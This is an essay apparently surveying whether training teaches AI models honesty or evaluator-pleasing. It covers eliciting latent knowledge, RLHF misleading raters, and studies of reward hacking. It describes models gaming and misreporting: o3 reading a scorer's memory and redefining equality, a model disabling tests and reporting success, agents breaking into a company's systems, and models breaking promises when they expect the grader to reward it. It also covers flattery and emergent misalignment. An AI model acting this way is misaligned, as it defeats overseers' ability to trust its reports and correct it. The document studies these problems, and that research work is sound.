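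Even a correct label can favour the pleasing policy if training rewards an exact match. A true answer can be worded in many ways, and a commenter on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that predicting which wording a person would choose takes a fairly good understanding of how that person thinks. The commenter suggests asking raters only whether one answer is unambiguously worse than another, and penalising the model only when its answer is. Training would then not penalise an honest answer for unexpected wording.

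Christiano and colleagues propose the same remedy and add others. A second AI could point out how a rater might be wrong, so that she withholds judgement in doubtful cases. Developers could also look for the few labels that most strongly push the model towards simulating people, and recheck or discard them. They think a mistake rate of one in a billion may be achievable on questions where people are confident. That seems optimistic for the crime system, because raters are rarely as certain about why burglaries fell as they can be about whether a diamond is in a brightly lit room.

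### When every label is correct

If the labels are perfect, the truthful policy and the pleasing one get the same scores, so the scores don't favour either one. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome to a coin toss. A coin with an unknown bias would be a closer comparison, because networks learn some kinds of policy more readily than others.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved versions of both results in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world as a diagram of variables and causes, and call an answer honest if it is the one the model itself considers most probable. Their "evaluation simulator" is a model that gives whatever answer its evaluator, either a person or an automatic system, considers most probable.

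Their first theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model is an evaluation simulator. This follows closely from the definitions, since "robustly capable" means getting the best possible expected score under every change of circumstances. If mistakes make some honest answers score badly, an honest model can't get the best possible score. Real training stops short of that score, so it could still produce a truthful policy if that policy has a short enough description.

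The second theorem covers perfect feedback. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from an engineer who makes no mistakes during training. The model might learn to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. These two policies give different answers only on code with flaws too subtle for her to notice. If the training method favours neither of two models that score equally well, it may produce either one.

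The theorem shows only that training may produce the pleasing policy, not how likely that is, so it is compatible with Christiano's view that good generalisation has a substantial chance. It also leaves open the possibility of avoiding the problem with a training method that isn't indifferent between the two policies. The paper makes an important simplifying assumption that people and the model divide the world into the same variables. A model with unfamiliar concepts would be harder to train for honesty, and it might not be clear what an honest answer from it would be.

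Another proposal is to stop rewarding answers for their effect on people. According to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, reinforcement learning from human feedback explicitly rewards outputs for their effect on evaluators' preferences. The paper's alternative, Scientist AI, would predict what agents will do and what will follow, without choosing its predictions to influence the result. That would remove a motive for manipulating people. But even a predictor with no aims could learn to predict what an evaluator will call true rather than what is true, and Friedl and colleagues say their results apply to such systems too.

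Christiano said in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* that he designs alignment methods not to rely on good generalisation. In much of his work on the diamond problem, he therefore looks for something other than scores to favour the truthful policy.

### Simplicity against speed

Penalising complexity during training might seem bound to favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The direct translator needs something like a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how a person thinks.

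Christiano and colleagues found two problems with this. One is that the dictionary grows as the predictor's concepts get further from a person's. Working out how many people are in a room is fairly easy if the predictor tracks rigid bodies. If it tracks molecules, atoms or fields, the translation gets longer and longer, while the model of a person stays the same size, so at some point the human simulator becomes simpler than the translator.

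The predictor may also already contain a model of people. Christiano's 2020 essay treats BAD as simple because BAD reuses knowledge that $M$ already has. A crime system has to predict residents and officers, and a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so neither would need to build its model of people from scratch.

*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* describes a possible way to reverse this, in which the machinery for honest answers would make up for its own complexity by also helping to describe the people who give the labels. A model of a labeller has to agree with the truth wherever the labeller was right, which rules out many possible models of her. If the honest machinery takes 5,000 bits to describe and saves 5,000 bits in describing the labeller, it adds nothing to the total. Christiano presented this as very much a work in progress.

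A better argument for the truthful policy is that it is faster. BAD has to work out what is true and then decide what to say. A model that reports its belief skips the second step. Similarly, the human simulator has to run through a person's reasoning to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up a result that the predictor has already calculated.

Ordinary training may do little to reward a policy for needing less computation. A typical network of fixed size does the same amount of arithmetic for each word whichever policy it has learned, so the extra step matters only if it uses capacity that would be valuable elsewhere. Developers could penalise computation, but Christiano doubted that they could simply replace a preference for simple models with a preference for fast ones. Simplicity seems to be an important reason models generalise, and giving it up could make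 them less capable.

A time penalty can also favour a reporter that simulates a person over one that directly translates what the predictor knows. If the predictor has ten trillion internal quantities, translating them may take longer than simulating one person. Christiano and colleagues still found this objection less damaging than the ones they raised against other methods, because the predictor has to do its own calculations anyway and the direct translator may be able to reuse more of them as the predictor grows. They left open whether a well-chosen set of difficult questions could make honest reporting reliably faster than simulation.

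"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" discusses a related method that penalises a reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's calculation. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen tears hours later. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief took the diamond. A human simulator has to wait for the rest of the predicted footage, because the tear would change what a viewer believes.

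The advantage reverses if the thief tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. The predictor can then compute that viewers will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the thief takes it, so a reporter rewarded for answering early does best by saying "safe" immediately.

A later suggestion was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a simulated viewer reaches the same conclusion whenever the footage looks the same, even though the truth may differ. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A bad reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose between stories that a viewer would find equally likely. Its answers would vary as much as honest ones without being any more accurate than a simulated viewer's. This trick is also much simpler and faster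 than translating whenever simulating people is.

These counterexamples are deliberately extreme, because Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, however uncommon. That standard is sensible for a safeguard that must never fail, but the counterexamples don't show that training usually produces the human simulator. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method could solve even the worst case.

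### What the model can see during training

Ngo gave a more practical reason to expect the truthful or obedient policy. A model receives its instructions every time it acts, but its rewards come afterwards, and developers never have to show them to the model. An aim that refers to the instructions can therefore use what the model already constantly represents, whereas the model would have to infer its rewards to aim at them.

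He also pointed out that early in training, a model isn't capable enough to fool people. When it tries to mislead raters, they notice and give it a lower score, so straightforward answers do better. By the time it could deceive them, it may already be in the habit of answering straightforwardly.

The argument that a model never sees its rewards gives good reason to doubt that it wants a high score in the training record, but less reason to doubt that it wants to say what the reader will believe. A model can pursue the second aim without seeing a reward, because it learned from human writing to predict how readers will react. It can also infer a good deal about its rewards from the many published explanations of how developers train chatbots.

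Christiano was wary of relying on a model's ignorance to protect people. In the 2020 essay he compared this to "security by obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works, and thought it would probably break down over time. If people have to rely on the model's ignorance, he would prefer the protection to depend on something the model can't work out, such as a random choice hidden from it.

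He took the argument about early training more seriously. He agreed that there is an intuitive jump between saying something because you believe it and saying it because it will score well, and that developers might exploit it if weak models are straightforward. But he found such approaches brittle, and thought people tended to be optimistic about them before anyone could test them.

Later training can also weaken a model's initial honesty. Suppose a model starts with a tendency to avoid statements that conflict with its own beliefs. This usually earns good scores, but it fails when a rater marks a true answer wrong or rewards a falsehood, and each failure weakens the tendency slightly. A tendency to avoid statements that conflict with the rater's beliefs would score well in those cases too, and it may be hardly more complex, since the model tracks both sets of beliefs. The 200 predictable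 mistakes in the earlier example would therefore push the model towards pleasing the rater. With clean labels this pressure would be much weaker, and it would matter more which tendency the model learned first.

### Whether reward becomes the aim

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks it is a mistake to conclude from these comparisons of policies' scores that a trained model wants a high score. He compares reward to a chisel because it changes the network, strengthening whatever internal processes led to the rewarded behaviour, without specifying what the model should want.

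Turner gives the example of a dog learning to stand on its hind legs. The trainer first gives it a treat for lifting its front paws. She does this to make the next stage of learning easier, not because lifting the paws is her goal. He argues that developers should likewise ask what thinking a reward will strengthen, and worry less about whether the reward captures everything they want.

He also rejects the assumption that networks care about reward by default. Nobody knows how to make a network reliably care about either human values or its reward signal. He thinks an aim that forms early can last, because a model that cares about something will have a reason to steer its later training so that it keeps caring about it. He calls this argument reasonably strong but not airtight.

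Turner's view removes one bad argument for expecting the pleasing policy, which is that a model trained with reward must end up pursuing reward. It doesn't settle which policy training will produce. When a model gives a true answer that also pleases the rater, the reward may strengthen a process that reports beliefs, a process that predicts approval, or some of each. If the rater accepts a pleasing falsehood, the reward strengthens whatever produced it. Turner considers the main difficulty to be that training may instil unwanted values.

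Ajeya Cotra, one of Christiano's co-authors on the diamond problem, expects ordinary training methods to produce the pleasing policy. In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to an essay on AI takeover, she imagines a model called Alex that understands its own situation and learns from human feedback on many tasks. She expects Alex to "play the training game", or do whatever scores best, even if that means deceiving people. She thinks anyone who expects otherwise is claiming to know a particular way in which training consistently fails to find the best-scoring policy.

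She describes evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would show that a model can recognise red, then correctly predict that rewarding it for approaching red objects will teach it to approach purple ones. If they could make many such predictions in different areas, she would be more confident in a prediction that Alex will be honest when dishonesty scores better.

Cotra's demand is fair when honesty lowers a model's score. It is less compelling when honesty scores just as well, because a model can then be honest even if training works as intended. Much therefore depends on whether developers can make honesty the best-scoring policy, and Cotra discusses several attempts that she thinks fall short.

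In one approach, better-informed people check what Alex tells less-informed people. Sixth graders score its honesty towards third graders, ninth graders score its honesty towards sixth graders, and so on. Alex might learn to always be honest, in case someone better informed is checking. But the developers will run out of better judges, and Alex could work out who the best available judges are and say whatever would satisfy them. Cotra writes that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s with its best scholars as judges, complete honesty would still not have scored best.

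She thinks more varied training would have a mixed effect. Judges with different politics and blind spots would leave Alex less certain about what it could get away with, so it might deceive people less often. But it would still seek the best score, and practice with unfamiliar situations could make it better at getting it. Asking Alex to justify its answers should work well in mathematics, where a proof is easy to check, and much less well in economics or policy, where a persuasive argument can be wrong.

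Alex might also raise its score without persuading anyone. It could edit the record of its actions before a judge reads it, or change the software so that pressing "thumbs down" records a "thumbs up". Cotra considers this more speculative, since people would treat it as a serious violation if they caught it. But a single successful attempt would earn a high reward, and training would then strengthen whatever had led Alex to try. She and Turner both describe this process, but they differ over how often a model will try something dishonest and be rewarded for it. Experiments on real models can help to answer that question.

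## Evidence that training teaches models to satisfy the evaluator

Since 2024, researchers have found many cases where a trained model scored well without doing what people wanted. Some support Christiano's argument more strongly than others, because the same bad behaviour can come from an aim, a habit or a mistake.

Suppose the crime system reports that burglaries have fallen when they have risen. It may be aiming to please whoever judges it, in which case it will report something else once it learns that the judge wants something else. It may have a habit of reporting good news, because good news usually scored well in training, in which case it will keep doing so in similar situations even when this plainly annoys the judge. Or it may have misread the figures or misunderstood the city's request, in which case better information should correct the report. Only aiming to please the judge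 is the instrumental policy. A habit can still do plenty of harm, but it is less likely to persist in situations unlike the system's training.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human feedback makes models more accurate or only more convincing. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a small Llama 2 model from Meta read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, a small DeepSeek coding model wrote programs, each of which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, about 34 per problem.

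The training feedback was an inexpensive substitute for human judgement. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and one on chatbot users' general preferences. In a pilot study of the programming task, people checked each program with about 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

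Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten minutes for each program, and were paid more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
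| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval went up while correctness barely changed. The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't getting lazy. Most judges, between 71% and 90% depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model was trained.

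The programming result comes closest to Christiano's argument. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the judge's tests, which the model had never trained on. So the model generalised from the feedback used in training to the slower feedback used in evaluation, but became no better at the task. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the feedback was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

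It is less clear that these models aimed to fool anyone. Wen and colleagues suggest that the coding model may have learned to predict people's tests, but there is a simpler explanation. The judges' tests were also simple, so a program that handled simple inputs and failed on hard ones could pass both sets without the model representing a judge at all. The researchers also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. A similar probe had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but this one did no better than chance. That might mean there was no internal sign of deception to find, or that the probe was designed to detect the wrong one.

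The result is also limited to models with about 7 billion parameters and judges who had ten minutes. With an hour, the judges would surely have caught more of the bad programs.

In another 2024 experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues let a model reason in private and gave it deliberately flawed rewards that encouraged misbehaviour such as telling people what they wanted to hear. Some of that misbehaviour generalised to tampering with the reward itself. Wen and colleagues object that rewards designed to be exploited may not show what happens in normal training. Later work partly answers this objection by finding that models from ordinary commercial training tamper with scoring code, but it has not shown that flattery leads to the tampering.

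### Flattery in ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated evaluations and in trials with a small group of users. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

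In this real case, a model did well on both training and evaluation feedback while getting worse by the standard that mattered. The case also supports Ngo's broader definition of evaluation feedback, which includes whatever leads people to withdraw a system. By that definition, evaluation caught the problem within a week, because the flattery was obvious. A model that flattered people only when they were unlikely to notice might have stayed in use.

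The episode doesn't show whether GPT-4o was trying to please people or had just learned a habit of complimenting them, since both would produce the same compliments. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from a research institute that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, describes another case at OpenAI, in which a reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention creatures, OpenAI used some of their answers to train further models, and several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively. This looks much more like habit, since a system trying to please people would be very unlikely to do this.

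### Cheating that the model recognises

Much of the cheating that METR found in OpenAI's o3 is hard to explain as plain error. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor. Instead, o3 wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned it. The code also disabled a step that the scorer needed to measure running time, so the solution seemed almost infinitely fast. In another case, o3 redefined "equals" so that any answer would match the right one.

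METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics task followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, though, it reliably labelled its exploits as what the user had intended, so some of its exploits may result from misjudging the user's intention.

Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference when METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts. According to the figures that MIRI reproduces, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt, and in 19 of 20 when METR asked it to use only methods the designers had probably intended. The difference is too small to show that the request backfired, but the request clearly didn't help. o3 also cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the task involved helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, although METR thought the model could probably tell that the scenario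 was contrived.

People who attempted METR's tasks could also have earned more money by cheating. METR knew of only one person who had cheated the way the models did, though people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the setting. METR detected cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, its broad set of software tasks, but in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggested the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because o3 could read the whole scoring function. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder. METR thought its tests were probably more like the tasks on which developers train models for high scores than like the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

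o3's behaviour on one task fits a learned habit especially well. o3 often assumed that the answers to some programming problems were stored nearby and wrote code to read them, although there were no answers to read. METR counted this as cheating because training might have taught o3 to do it. But an agent looking for the best way to score might also have checked for answers, so this behaviour doesn't settle whether o3 was acting out of habit.

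By 2026, cheating was making it hard to measure what models could do. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would later face. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because some of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours.

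METR considered none of these figures robust. But the highest, about 24 times the standard estimate, is roughly what an evaluator who noticed no cheating would have reported. The gap shows how much unnoticed cheating can inflate results, even on a careful evaluation. It doesn't show why Sol cheated, and METR warned that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat. Two months later, METR reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a test, and concluded that the agents seemed to have focused mainly on how the scorer worked.

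METR also warned against using a second model to detect cheating and penalise it in training. This would discourage some cheating, but it would also reward the model for cheating in ways the detector misses. METR preferred to use each detected case to repair the scoring program, so that the trick no longer raised the model's score.

### Models that reason about their grader

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of that reasoning is about who is scoring them. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of metagaming, its term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task as described. For example, a model fixing code may speculate about which hidden tests will run after it finishes.

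OpenAI's researchers studied o3 during a period of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. Metagaming became more common, both on tests of safe behaviour and on difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose on a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model also searched its files for a grader more often, and it started using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was judging it. The researchers had to read many transcripts to notice this use of words.

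Later safety training had uneven effects. In a test where an agent can falsify safety logs to avoid a penalty, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and bad actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a third test, where a model has a reason to do badly on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and bad actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model improved on the log test because it had learned better motives or whether it had just stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

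*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a 2026 post that discusses the same models, gives a reason to doubt that the effects of safety training last. It quotes the researchers' observation that reasoning about reward increased again when they gave models more capabilities training after safety training, though they had not studied this in depth.

Metagaming appears to be rare in everyday use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations between its staff and its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns from public use. These figures include only reasoning that a model wrote down and a monitor flagged, so they could be far too low. Even so, they make it seem unlikely that the models think about their graders all the time.

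A model that reasons about its grader can also be wrong about what the grader rewards. OpenAI's study *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes how a model might correctly recognise a safety test but conclude that it rewards obeying dangerous instructions. A contributor to the study's online discussion says that models often persuade themselves that a harmful action is what the developers wanted. Such a model is mistaken about people's intentions, though the mistake may be convenient for it.

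A model's written reasoning can't settle which of the three explanations is right, because the model may mention a grader and then do what it would have done anyway, or act on a belief about the grader that it never mentions.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what a model believed its grader rewarded and observed whether its behaviour changed too. A model that aims to please the grader should change its behaviour to match the new belief, while one acting out of habit should mostly behave as before.

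The researchers trained each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described a grader's preferences as facts. They did this instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognised such a prompt as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. The documents never described how an AI model behaved, so the model had no example to copy.

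In an early version, the documents described the preference of only one authority, such as the grader. This failed because a model might conclude that users wanted the same thing and change its behaviour for their sake. The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and the company's leadership preferred single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy uses double quotation marks, the measure is

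$$R(\text{grader wants double, leadership single}) - R(\text{grader wants single, leadership double})$$

The result is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows leadership, and about zero if it ignores both.

Højmark and colleagues first tested their method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it usually identified the right one. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training, and the original model had already favoured the grader.

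They then examined four versions of o3 from different points in its capabilities training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew as training went on. The models' choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed much less. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

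Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In this test, a model promises a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then finds that it can't finish its task without it. These are the rates at which an early and a late version of o3 broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
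|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under one belief as under the other for the early version, and about 68 times as high for the late version. The late version also showed a much larger gap on the test with falsified safety logs.

The late version already broke its promise at about the same 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks made little difference. The large change came when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty and began keeping a promise it had usually broken. This is strong evidence that breaking the promise wasn't a fixed habit. It also shows how a safety test could mislead a developer, because the model would have appeared honest if it expected the test to reward honesty.

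Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had taught a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the original model shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the original shifted by 2 points and the cheating version by 15. None of the documents mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than that.

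Research at a third developer, Anthropic, provides some support. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers found an internal representation of the grader in the model Claude Fable 5. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

The o3 experiment's main weakness is that it tested versions without safety training, which the public never used. All four versions came from one training run, and most tasks were short and simple. The rise was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The documents might also have changed the models in ways nobody measured. The method also gives the same result whether a model follows its grader for the sake of approval itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining.

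### Habits, aims and their effect on users

If models aim to please graders, it is hard to explain why so many people find them useful. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), by Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, argues that a system that always pursued reward would waste enormous amounts of time on tricks that work only in training. Nostalgebraist reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with METR's record for cheating, never seems to cheat in the writer's routine use.

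Nostalgebraist distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit", and thinks that most of what users complain about is reflex. For example, Anthropic's Opus models exaggerate how well a task has gone. A model trying to satisfy the user would stop when the user objected, but Opus readily agrees that the habit is annoying and hardly ever stops.

That is good evidence that the model isn't trying to please the user, but weaker evidence that it isn't trying to please a grader, because a user's complaint may not change what the model believes a grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues found that models can treat users and graders very differently.

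One of those researchers objected in the comments that models regularly cheat in ordinary coding work, and pointed to the experiment with the invented documents. Nostalgebraist agreed in reply that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but said the post's claim was about context. On this view, a model can pursue reward flexibly when a task looks like a graded exercise and behave quite differently elsewhere. This seems to fit the evidence best, because it explains why o3 cheated so much more on RE-Bench than on HCAST, and why metagaming is common in tests and apparently rare in ordinary chats.

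Another commenter thought that the length of a run might matter more than whether it looks graded. This person gets good results when supervising a model closely, but left one running for hours with instructions to keep working until several hundred tests passed. The model reported success, but it had disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and written the expected answers to 10 others directly into the program.

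This behaviour is arguably not dishonesty. A person caught doing it would probably make excuses or lie again, but models more often admit it at once, apologise, and do the same thing in the next session. That looks more like a bad habit than a plan to deceive. OpenAI also looked for signs that o3 had become generally malicious during its capabilities training, and found none.

The commenter was left with 25 tests that checked nothing and a report to the contrary, whatever the model's motive. The motive does matter for what a developer should do next. Training on more examples of honest reports may remove a habit of misreporting, but if the model is aiming to satisfy the grader, the same training may teach it only that graders now check for disabled tests.

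A habit that a model shows only on graded tasks can also appear in real use. The crime system receives a new count of reported crimes every week for as long as the city uses it. A model that learned its habits from scored exercises could treat running the city's policing as another scored exercise.

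## Evidence that training teaches models the intention behind the feedback

After a few corrections, a new colleague usually works out what they were for. If models do the same, feedback on easily measured things might teach them what people want, even though nobody measured it. Some of the best evidence that they do comes from experiments in which researchers trained models to behave badly.

### Characters learned from text

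*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how training could teach a model the intention behind feedback. To predict the next word of a story or a forum argument, a model has to keep track of what the people in it believe and want. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, not knowing he wants the same job. A pretrained model continued the story by having David write her a lukewarm reference. By the end of pretraining, a model can imitate a huge range of characters, or personas. Post-training then picks out one, the helpful Assistant, and refines it.

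On this account, each approved answer is evidence about what sort of character is speaking, and training makes the model more like a character who would give that answer. Feedback therefore doesn't have to create a motive from scratch.

The strictest version treats training as an update of probabilities. For two possible characters, A and B,

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{answers})}{P(B \mid \text{answers})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{answers} \mid A)}{P(\text{answers} \mid B)}$$

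Suppose A is a conscientious adviser and B is a careless one, and B starts out 1,000 times as probable as A. If A is four times as likely as B to give each of ten approved answers, the ten answers together favour A by a factor of $4^{10}$, or about a million. A then ends up about 1,000 times as probable as B.

If the alternative to the honest adviser is a flatterer who says whatever the rater will believe, rather than a careless adviser, answers that the rater can check don't distinguish the two. But if the rater approves a comforting falsehood that the honest adviser would tell 1% of the time and the flatterer 50% of the time, that one answer shifts the odds towards the flatterer by a factor of 50. Human writing contains many flatterers, so choosing among characters familiar from it doesn't by itself favour honesty.

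Marks and colleagues think the strict version goes somewhat beyond the evidence, but they cite several findings that support a looser one. Researchers have identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. They found the same pattern in models before post-training, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many sentences stating that an AI called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

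### InstructGPT and unfamiliar instructions

An early reason for optimism was how little feedback it took to make a pretrained model useful. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 models on human feedback, and people preferred its answers to those of a pretrained model 100 times larger. The extra training used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3, and about 20,000 hours of human feedback, roughly a year of full-time work for ten people.

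InstructGPT also followed instructions in Spanish and about programming well, although both were rare in its feedback data. One explanation is that the feedback had selected a general concept of following instructions, which the model could apply in any language it had learned.

OpenAI did not claim to have solved the problem. InstructGPT sometimes failed to follow simple instructions and wasn't always truthful, and OpenAI worried that later models might learn to tell evaluators what they wanted to hear. InstructGPT's good answers in Spanish don't address that worry, since a model that aims to please Spanish speakers would also follow their instructions.

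### What reward models had learned

To find out whether models learn to follow instructions or something similar, researchers need cases where the two lead to different answers. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built many such cases in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They trained reward models to choose the better of two responses on one kind of task and tested them on another, using 69 pairs of training and test data.

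The results were impressive in tests where the only change was a move to very different subject matter. A reward model based on Meta's LLaMA-30B was trained only to judge answers to Python programming problems, but it chose correctly on 84% of questions about American history, where guessing would score 50%. That was 87% of the accuracy it could reach when trained on history questions.

Other tests checked for particular misunderstandings. One instruction asked for the name of an animal that barks and said not to use capital letters, even though the responder would receive $100 for using them. Trained reward models often preferred the response that used capital letters to get the money. They also preferred correct answers when the instruction explicitly asked for wrong ones, and favoured some common human misconceptions.

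Clymer and colleagues found a pattern in these mistakes. Before any feedback, a pretrained model can choose between two responses by picking the one it assigns a higher probability. Across the tests, the trained reward models matched this rule's choice 70% of the time and the correct answer only 66%. They seemed to have learned to prefer what a familiar kind of person on the internet would write, such as a response that takes the $100.

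This fits the idea that feedback selects something the model has already learned, but here it selected the wrong thing. Following instructions and sounding like an agreeable person lead to the same response on nearly all ordinary examples. In the crime system, answering like a candid analyst and answering like a reassuring official might lead to the same response just as often.

Larger models did better on unfamiliar material, but on average no better on the tests for misunderstandings. Clymer and colleagues also tried methods for finding the right concept directly in a model's internal activity. The best method closed about a quarter of the gap between the simple rule and the highest accuracy they thought achievable, compared with about a twelfth for standard training. But the best method still did about as well as guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15 hardest tests.

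The models date from 2023 and had between 3 and 30 billion parameters, so current models might do much better. The study also tested only models that judge answers. A model trained to write answers that such a judge rates highly could still exploit the judge's rare mistakes.

### From bad code to bad character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for the flaws and weren't told about them. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Models trained on secure code didn't do this. Betley and colleagues called this broad effect of narrow training emergent misalignment.

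*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Good advice in the same fields had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, perhaps because the obviously wrong advice often looked like a joke.

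Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate patterns, called features. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The strongest was most active on passages spoken by morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and reducing it made the badly trained models behave better.

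They suggest that the model had learned about such characters in pretraining. When it was trained to give bad advice about cars, making the villain more active was an effective way to do so, and this brought out the villain's other traits too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, support this with evidence from four models that anyone can download. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

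Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training could leave a model badly misaligned on some questions and much less so on others. They could partly predict which questions would be worse from the model's internal activity on each one before that training. This also suggests that the bad behaviour depends on what the model had already learned.

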